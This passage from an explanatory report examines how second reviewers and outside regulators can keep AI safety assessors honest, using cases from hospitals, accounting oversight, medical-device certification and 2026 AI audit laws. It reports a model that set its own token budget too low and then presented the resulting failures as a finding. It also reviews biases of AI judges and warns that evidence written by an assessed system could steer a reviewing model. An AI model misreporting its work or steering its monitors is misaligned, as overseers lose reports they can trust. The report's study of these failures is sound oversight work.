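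If each reviewer finds 29% of the major errors and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers together find 49%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they find 43%. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes new forms of peer review, summarises results in which trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the advantage had disappeared six months later.

A second reviewer at an AI assessor should do better than the journal reviewers in these trials. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, and they see a finished paper without the laboratory records, so many errors are not visible to them. A second reviewer with every prompt, answer and score can compare the report with the logs. The trials are most relevant to a second reviewer who reads only the report, because that job is much like a journal reviewer's.

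### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This resembles a second-reviewer gate because the dose should not go ahead without the second nurse's agreement. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is a 29% reduction, but the researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

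A much more detailed study found no benefit from the usual kind of check. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the checks the hospital required, but the second nurse rarely worked independently. Usually the first nurse had "primed" the second by sharing information that the second should have worked out alone. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a single nurse working alone.

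Errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Nurses who volunteer for a check may pay more attention to it. They may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot fully separate the two effects.

Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If double-checking prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, as in the older study, preventing each error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals and decades. Checking might still be worth the time for a potentially fatal dose.

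Double-checking is harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check and could still have corrected, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step during the check without recognising that it was wrong.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies that compared one checker with two did not establish whether the second check was independent, so the review does not show that independent checks fail. It is still a good reason to doubt that a second signature alone achieves much.

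### How reviews become rubber stamps

A second reviewer is also normally primed. She usually reads the lead assessor's conclusion first, then the reasons for it, and then considers whether she disagrees. By then she has seen a coherent story and has to notice what it leaves out. If she reads only the summary, she sees none of the evidence that might contradict it.

Deference adds to this. The lead has spent months with the developer's systems, and the reviewer has spent four days with the file. When something puzzles her, she may reasonably assume that he understands it and she doesn't. This assumption is usually correct, which makes it hard to notice when it isn't.

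An objection is more disruptive when the reviewer gets involved late. If she first objects to a small sample two days before the developer's launch, the team may need three more weeks of testing, which would make the developer miss its date and lead her colleagues to blame her. She therefore needs to be much more certain to object then than at the planning stage, although the flaw is the same.

People check less carefully when they are short of time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists several main obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not mean that anyone checked carefully. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

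A reviewer who almost never sees a bad file also becomes worse at recognising one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Better assessors would produce fewer bad files, so their reviewers may become less alert.

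### Blind repetition, planted errors and earlier reviews

The most direct way to reduce shared misses is to have the reviewer repeat part of the work before she sees the team's results. In an AI assessment, she could score a random sample of the model's answers and then compare her scores with the team's. This prevents the team's results from priming her, and the comparison can also give an estimate of how many problems both she and the team missed.

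Suppose the lead marks 20 answers as harmful. A second scorer, who hasn't seen the lead's marks, marks 15, and 12 of these are also on the lead's list. The lead has found 12 of the second scorer's 15, or 80%. If the lead found the same share of all harmful answers, there are about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 in total. The two scorers found 23 together, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But the estimate is too low if both scorers overlook the same kind of answer, for example because neither knows that a harmless-looking chemical is a precursor to a poison. So the second scorer should have different training from the lead, or at least different instructions.

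Blind repetition, like the back-checks in Gujarat, suits measurements better than broad judgments. For broad judgments, the reviewer could still write down her own view of the evidence on a few central questions before reading the lead's. This would take her perhaps half a day and would put any disagreement on record before she had a chance to defer to the lead.

An assessing organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in the files they review. Someone outside the team changes a model version, deletes some failed runs or overstates a conclusion, and records each change. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors over a year, her measured catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. Pooling results from several reviewers would narrow that range for the organisation as a whole. Planted errors also make bad files more common, which should keep reviewers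 more alert.

Real flaws may be subtler than planted ones, so the measured rate probably overstates how many real flaws reviewers catch. A planted error left in the file could end up in a published report. The certification software should block the certificate until whoever planted the errors confirms that the team has removed them all. Practising on copies of old files avoids this risk, but reviewers would know they were being tested.

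Reviewing in stages makes it easier for the reviewer to object, but once she has approved a plan, she has a reason to defend it. A large organisation could have one reviewer approve the plan and a different one approve the report. A small one may have to accept this risk, which seems better than bringing in its only reviewer two days before the deadline.

Reminders and checklists take little effort but are weak when used alone. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that emailing journal reviewers to remind them of checklist items probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods. Training may slightly improve error detection. The benefit in the *BMJ* trial disappeared within six months, so an organisation that relies on training should repeat it at least twice a year and use planted errors to check whether it still works.

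### Why a low rejection rate proves nothing

A low rejection rate can mean either that the assessments are good or that the reviewers are careless, so it isn't enough on its own to identify rubber-stamping. The table compares two invented organisations that each review 1,000 drafts and never reject a sound one.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak drafts | 25 | 400 |
| Share of weak drafts that reviewers catch | 80% | 5% |
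| Drafts rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Weak assessments among the 980 certificates issued | 5 | 380 |

Organisations A and B both reject 2% of drafts, but 0.5% of A's certificates rest on weak work, compared with 39% of B's. A high rejection rate is also hard to interpret, since it may come from poor assessors or from a reviewer who objects to trivial things. Involving the reviewer early lowers the rate, because the team fixes faults before the final draft. Setting a target for the rate would make it worthless as a measure, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting drafts over formatting.

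The rate at which a reviewer requires changes becomes useful when combined with other evidence. An organisation could record every change she required, how serious it was and when she raised it. Suppose she requires no important changes in 50 files. If she also misses most planted errors, she is probably not reading the files properly, but if she catches nearly all of them, the teams are probably doing good work. Outside back-checks of finished certificates would then show whether flaws still get through.

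### AI models as second reviewers

An AI reviewer is attractive to a small assessor with one overworked reviewer because it can read all 300 answers in a test within minutes, doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. Much of the audit evidence is also text that language models already grade routinely. But a second reviewer's usefulness depends on noticing what others missed, and several recent studies suggest that AI models miss many of the same problems.

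A model may favour its own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured this in 20 models, using pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among those that most favoured their own answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own. An assessor therefore could not assume that a developer's model would be neutral when reviewing an assessment of itself, though it would not necessarily be lenient.

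*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that graded against specific criteria, which is closer to how an auditor works. Self-preference weakened in some comparisons between models of similar ability but never disappeared. Having the judge reason for longer did not reduce it and may have increased it.

Some of the apparent favouritism is poor judgment. A model that cannot solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer, but it would accept another model's wrong answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this in testing 11 models. Their measured self-preference almost vanished on a set of mathematics problems, but it remained statistically significant in seven of them on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The distinction matters less for an audit, because a bad assessment passes whether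 the reviewer is biased or a poor judge.

#### Models that make the same mistakes

Choosing a reviewer from a different developer removes the most obvious form of self-review, but the two models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. The two best models available may therefore make similar errors.

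A different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are built specifically for such judgments. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model, even with more reasoning effort. Some of these errors may be cases where human raters disagreed, so the true overlap could be smaller.

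Adding more judges runs into the same problem. The correction for repeated wordings of a request also applies to judges, so nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also finds that extra judges help less than the same number of independent ones would. It examines a simple test that needs no answer key: asking a model about a claim and about its opposite. A model that agrees with both must be wrong about one. But the test finds no contradiction when several models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

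#### Reviewing real research work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own research and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the amount of text a model may produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An AI reviewer would have to catch this kind of mistake, because in a safety assessment it could make a dangerous model look incapable.

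Newer models still had the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A reviewer with that preference might reject a sound human assessment and approve a worse one written by a model.

These results come from general research and grading tasks, since no one has yet published a trial of AI models as second reviewers of AI safety audits. Models improve quickly, and many of those in the self-preference studies are already old. The joint-miss formula still gives a sensible way to decide whether to use one. A model's value depends on the share of the human team's misses that it catches, which auditors can measure by planting errors. A model that found only 40% of all flaws could be very valuable if most of those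 were flaws that people overlook, such as a single inconsistent version number in 4,000 pages of logs.

For now, an AI model should read the whole file and list possible problems, while a qualified person decides whether to approve the work. She should do her own blind sample before opening the model's list, because the list will prime her just as a colleague's conclusion would. The model should not come from the developer under assessment or be the one that scored the original test, because a model that scored the test would probably accept its own mistakes again. The organisation also has to guard against text in the evidence that could steer the reviewing model, since the assessed system wrote much of that evidence.

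## Who inspects and penalises the assessors

The organisation that issues a certificate also employs the second reviewer, sets the limit on overrides and decides whether to plant errors in her files. Managers who want quicker approvals can relax all of these safeguards. An outside body can prevent this if it has the power to inspect the files and to impose penalties that exceed the profit from careless or dishonest work. It needs the files because a published report rarely shows how little work went into it.

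In the earlier example, an assessor gained $10 million by staying silent, which was profitable unless the chance of exposure was above about 17%. If an overseer opens one file in ten and recognises the hidden flaw in 60% of those, the chance of exposure is only 6%. To make silence unprofitable, the overseer would have to open nearly three files in ten or raise an exposed assessor's loss from $60 million to about $167 million, which few assessors could pay. Frontier AI has so few developers that an overseer could probably open every file.

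### Forms of outside control

The table runs roughly from weak to strong.

| Form | What triggers action | Who acts | What the assessor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | A false or missing entry | The office that keeps the register | Its listing |
| Peer review | A scheduled review | Another firm, under a professional body | Time spent on corrections, then its place in the programme |
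| Accreditation | A scheduled check or a complaint | An accreditation body | Accredited status, and clients who insist on it |
| Official designation | Failure to meet legal criteria | A government authority | The right to do assessments that the law requires |
| Inspection with published findings | A schedule or signs of risk | A public inspector | Reputation and clients |
| Fines and loss of licence | A proven breach | A regulator | Money, or the right to practise |
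| Civil liability | Harm to someone with a right to sue | The injured party, through a court | Damages, up to everything it owns |

A register can reveal an undisclosed shareholding but not a badly designed test. An accreditation body checks the assessor's work more closely by reading its procedures and a sample of its files and watching some of its staff at work. An assessor that loses accreditation can still sell to clients who don't care about accreditation, unless the law reserves the work for designated bodies. The European Union does this for many medical devices. Private companies called notified bodies decide whether the devices may go on sale, and a government authority can withdraw a company's designation.

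Civil liability needs no regulator, and a court can order the assessor to hand over its files. But liability works only after the harm is done, and judges have limited who may sue. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditor generally owes no duty of care to investors who rely on the audit report when they buy shares.

### Peer review and the Delve allegations

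Until 2002, American accountants mostly policed their own audits of listed companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants ran a programme in which the large firms reviewed one another, so each reviewing firm knew that a competitor from the same small group would later review it. The profession also funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the programme. In 2000, when the SEC wanted the board to check whether firms were obeying the independence rules, the profession's representatives refused to pay for the reviews. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte published a favourable peer review of Arthur Andersen's quality controls that had not covered the Enron audit.

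Peer review did carry some information. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one.

The AICPA still runs peer review for accountants' other work, on a three-year cycle according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The programme can require corrective action and can end the enrolment of a firm that refuses to cooperate. Its scope includes SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how well a technology company protects its customers' data. Many software buyers ask for these reports. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says some firms rely too heavily on third-party platforms that help produce them.

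In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the compliance platform Delve of inventing evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for "certification mills" to approve. The writer also alleged that Delve's supposedly US-based auditors were really Indian firms working through American shell companies (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). In January Delve had told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers, and investors had valued it at $300 million (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). The writer, whose employer was a client, says suspicions began in December 2025, when a few hundred clients heard that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports. Delve rejects the accusations and says its critics misrepresented its policy templates, which it describes as standard in the industry. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up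 founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

These allegations come from an anonymous source, but the peer review timetable would make such a scheme possible. *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, by the vendor Lema, points out that a new accounting firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. The first review is normally due about 18 months after enrolment, by which time a firm selling 20 reports a month would have sold 360. Lema adds that the AICPA has promised action against any members involved who broke professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review. A body overseeing AI safety assessors could close this gap by examining a new assessor's first few files before the assessor issues any certificates.

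### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to replace the profession's own supervision of listed-company audits. The board is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. An accounting firm must register with the board before auditing a listed company.

Auditors cannot cut off the PCAOB's funding as they did its predecessor's. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the $306 million support fee for 2026, and brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

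The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits, read the working papers and question the audit team. The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it. After the board settles the final text, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review before publication. The published report describes the faulty audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality system stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This rewards firms for fixing problems promptly, but it hides from clients what may be the most useful information about a firm.

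For serious breaches, the board can fine firms and individuals, bar people from working for registered firms and revoke a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty at the time, for widespread cheating on training tests.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the Senate removed the provision (CLS Blue Sky Blog). The SEC then replaced most of the board's members. It has been able to dismiss them at will since 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down their protection from removal. Earlier administrations had also used this power. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*,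 2026).

The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called it a first step towards refocusing the board on its core mission (Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The budget cuts $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, and halves the board chairman's pay from about $673,000. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) notes that salaries were high partly to attract experts from the private sector. George Botic, then the board's acting chairman, defended the budget, saying the board was already spending about 6% less than planned in 2025 and could still do its job well (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025)).

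Christina Ho, an outgoing board member, wanted deeper cuts. She argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that if rising deficiency rates had justified a larger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one. But deficiency rates depend on how hard inspectors look as well as on the quality of audits. A board that looked less hard would find fewer deficiencies, and could then cite the lower rate as a reason to look even less.

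Logothetis has called modernising inspections his top priority. He wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, which he says could let the board inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). This is sensible as long as inspectors also pick some audits that the firm considers safe. In November 2026 the board set up five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell (2026), *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The board's legal authority covers the auditors of listed companies, brokers and dealers, so the new unit does not give it oversight of AI safety assessors.

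### Whether inspection improves audits

Some foreign governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals as a natural experiment in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* Auditors whom the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and tolerated less manipulation of profits than auditors it could not inspect. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspectable auditors were better all along. However, other differences between the countries that allowed inspections and those that refused may have changed over the same years.

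*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared audits that came under inspection at different times. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor had come under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Inspections seem to have influenced clients less. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that PCAOB reports had little effect on which audit firms gained or lost business, whereas the old peer reviews had affected this. A plausible reason is the secrecy about quality systems.

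Inspection probably improves audits, though these studies rely on indirect measures. An auditor who fears inspectors may issue unnecessary warnings, which would look like better work if quality is measured by the number of warnings. None of these studies assigned inspections at random. The back-checks in Gujarat were random, but the payment system changed at the same time.

### The PIP breast implants

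Some 300,000 or more women worldwide received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP needed approval from a notified body to sell the implants in the European Union, so it hired one, the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV examined and approved the design documents and the factory's quality system. The documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

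TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never read the company's business records or ordered tests of the finished implants. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after a rise in reports of ruptured implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later, but held in another case in 2020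 that a notified body which neglects its duties can be liable to patients.

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent. Such a distant threat is unlikely to worry a manager who wants to renew a contract next year.

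The EU also changed its rules with a 2017 regulation that requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, test samples and carry liability insurance. AI laws should be similarly specific. An assessor that reads only a developer's documents could approve a safety filter that customers never receive, much as TÜV approved a gel that most patients did not get. A general duty of care might not require the assessor to test the version on sale, since the Court of Justice declined to read specific checks into the old European rules.

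### Proposals for an auditor of AI auditors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks leading developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications and quality oversight she recommends. The gap she describes is still a strong argument for common rules, and she accepts that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

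Desai welcomes a joint product from the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2 examinations with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests is useful because these systems change so often. But the AICPA now promotes the product while also running the peer reviews meant to catch accountants who do such work badly.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for assessors, inspect their work, accredit them, and fine them or withdraw accreditation for serious violations. A government would give final approval to its standards. They suggest inspecting an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access. The body could pay more than government salaries, which they consider critical for recruiting people who could otherwise take lucrative industry jobs. The PCAOB's pay cuts show that a government that controls the budget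 can remove that advantage.

Since legislation may take years, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality in the meantime, with public reports at least quarterly. One measure would be whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing and where Brundage and four of his co-authors work, might be well placed to run these studies. However, it has no power to inspect an assessor's files or punish anyone, and because it wants the audit market to grow, it may hesitate to publish evidence that many audits are poor.

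Liability rules for AI assessors are harder to design than inspection rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors have far less money than developers, and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. A developer could also sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce these risks, but should never leave both the developer and the assessor free of liability for the same harm. Compulsory insurance, like that required of notified bodies, would help to compensate victims, but it would weaken the deterrent against careless work unless insurers charged careless assessors more.

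### Capture of the overseer

An overseer can come to serve the firms it supervises. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating in training tests. The overseer's inspectors therefore need cooling-off periods too, and only a few people should know which files they will inspect.

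To reduce industry influence, Brundage and colleagues want many board members to come from outside both AI and auditing. They would protect the body from any one government by giving it several sources of funding and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. These arrangements would have made the American changes of 2026 harder to carry out. Shared control of the board could also let governments with large AI industries block strict members, so the participating governments would need to agree in advance on what happens when they disagree.

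Secrecy makes regulatory capture hard to detect. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that a law firm advised auditors in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully. The law keeps those challenges confidential. A body overseeing AI safety assessors could publish how many findings they challenged and how many it withdrew, with reasons, without revealing developers' secrets.

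### Competition to be lenient

More assessors should mean lower prices and more expertise, but if developers choose among them, some assessors may compete by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages that faced more local competition passed more cars, and garages tended to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state limited garages' prices, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

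The same thing can happen among officially designated bodies. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious new metal hip whose design resembled one already withdrawn as dangerous. They found a Slovak notified body that was prepared to approve it.

If assessors can choose who accredits them, the accreditation bodies may also compete to be lenient. EU law allows each member state only one accreditation body and bars these bodies from competing with one another. For AI, the standard contract terms that Brundage and colleagues recommend would stop developers from seeking out the weakest audit scope. The overseer could also inspect the assessors with the highest approval rates first, as long as it examines some strict ones too.

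### Barriers to new assessors

Oversight costs money, and large accounting firms can spread that cost over thousands of clients. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies after the 2002 reforms. Those that left had generally done worse work than those that stayed, so their exit probably raised average quality. AI might be different, because the best technical assessors are small, and a large firm may have an excellent compliance department but nobody who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

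Europe's stricter rules for medical devices also left too few notified bodies to recertify existing products in time, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. A small biosecurity group could then qualify in its own field without building the administration of an accounting firm. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation do limited technical work on an audit, and they want to train academics as part-time auditors.

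### Licensing before the methods are settled

A licence implies that the holder knows how to do the job, but AI assessors do not yet agree on how to establish that a model is safe. Detailed rules could preserve poor methods, since official standards often take years to change while models change within months. Developers and assessors would also learn to satisfy the rules instead of reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting lasting standards for an audit's goals while keeping its methods flexible.

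Flexible methods make bad judgment hard to punish. If two competent teams given the same evidence disagreed about 40% of the time, an overseer could not treat an assessor's disagreement with its inspectors as proof of negligence. It could still penalise an assessor for hiding a conflict of interest, deleting failed tests or claiming to have tested a version it never had. The overseer could start with those offences and issue two-year licences, so that at each renewal it would apply whatever methods had by then proved reliable.

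## What AI audit laws and standards require on independence and review

No American law yet requires a second reviewer for an AI audit. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire auditors but has no system for checking those auditors. California will register AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. A bill in Congress would combine the two approaches but leave much of the detail to later regulations.

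### What each text covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois enacted it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds the Act very similar to earlier laws in California and New York, except for the audits.

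From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the main section of the act, which requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework duty begins on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

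California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. It probably excludes tests of how much information a model can provide about biological weapons, although many specialist assessors run such tests.

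The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the law does not require any company to hire an IVO. An early draft gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because certification would have created a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This change weakens developers' incentive to hire an IVO, and also their incentive to choose a lenient one. Virginia has chosen to study IVOs.

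The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create two levels of checking:

- A large developer would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. The threshold is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A very large developer would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, and to report at least every six months. The threshold is more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

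LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, and it lists no later action. A discussion draft from 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also included a subtitle on independent verification. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). If Congress passed the bill, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent.

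The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has much less legal force. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. Desai notes that the accord does call for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response. That could help if managers tried to suppress a report, but the committee would still depend on the assessor the company had picked.

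Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies to assess some high-risk AI systems, but not general-purpose models. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer can go without external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

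Voluntary standards also exist for assessors. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. It is binding only if a contract or a law requires it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

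Under all the American texts, the company chooses its own auditor. None uses random assignment or central payment, two of the changes that worked together in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would limit the largest developers to licensed IVOs, but they could still pick the one they expected to be most lenient.

The clearest exception is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission needs a reason to investigate before it can use this power, so these evaluations do not replace routine audits.

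Illinois lets the developer pay the auditor but bans contingent fees, where the payment or its amount depends on the results. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for yearly compliance audits and leaves the conflict rules for IVOs to regulations. The Digital Services Act also bans contingent fees and requires the platform to pay for the audit. AB 1405 does not mention contingent fees, but one might still disqualify an auditor under the law's general test, which covers any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

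SB 813 bans contingent fees and allows payment at "reasonable market rates". These rules should make it harder for a developer to buy a good result with an inflated fee. They do less to prevent careless work, because the market rate may be too low to pay for a careful audit, as it was in Gujarat.

A ban on contingent fees also leaves developers with their strongest influence over auditors, the power to replace them. An Illinois developer that dislikes a report can pay the bill in full and hire another auditor the next year without announcing or explaining the change. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. Illinois could copy that rule at little cost.

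### Shares and financial dependence

In Illinois, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This covers a developer that invests in an auditing firm as well as an auditor that owns the developer's shares. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether, for example, a large annual gift of free tokens would count.

The ban also names only the developer and the auditor. If the developer's parent company owned a tenth of the auditor, the clause would not clearly apply, even though the act defines "affiliate" and uses the term elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has the same gap. The Digital Services Act avoids it by requiring auditors to be independent of any legal person connected to the platform.

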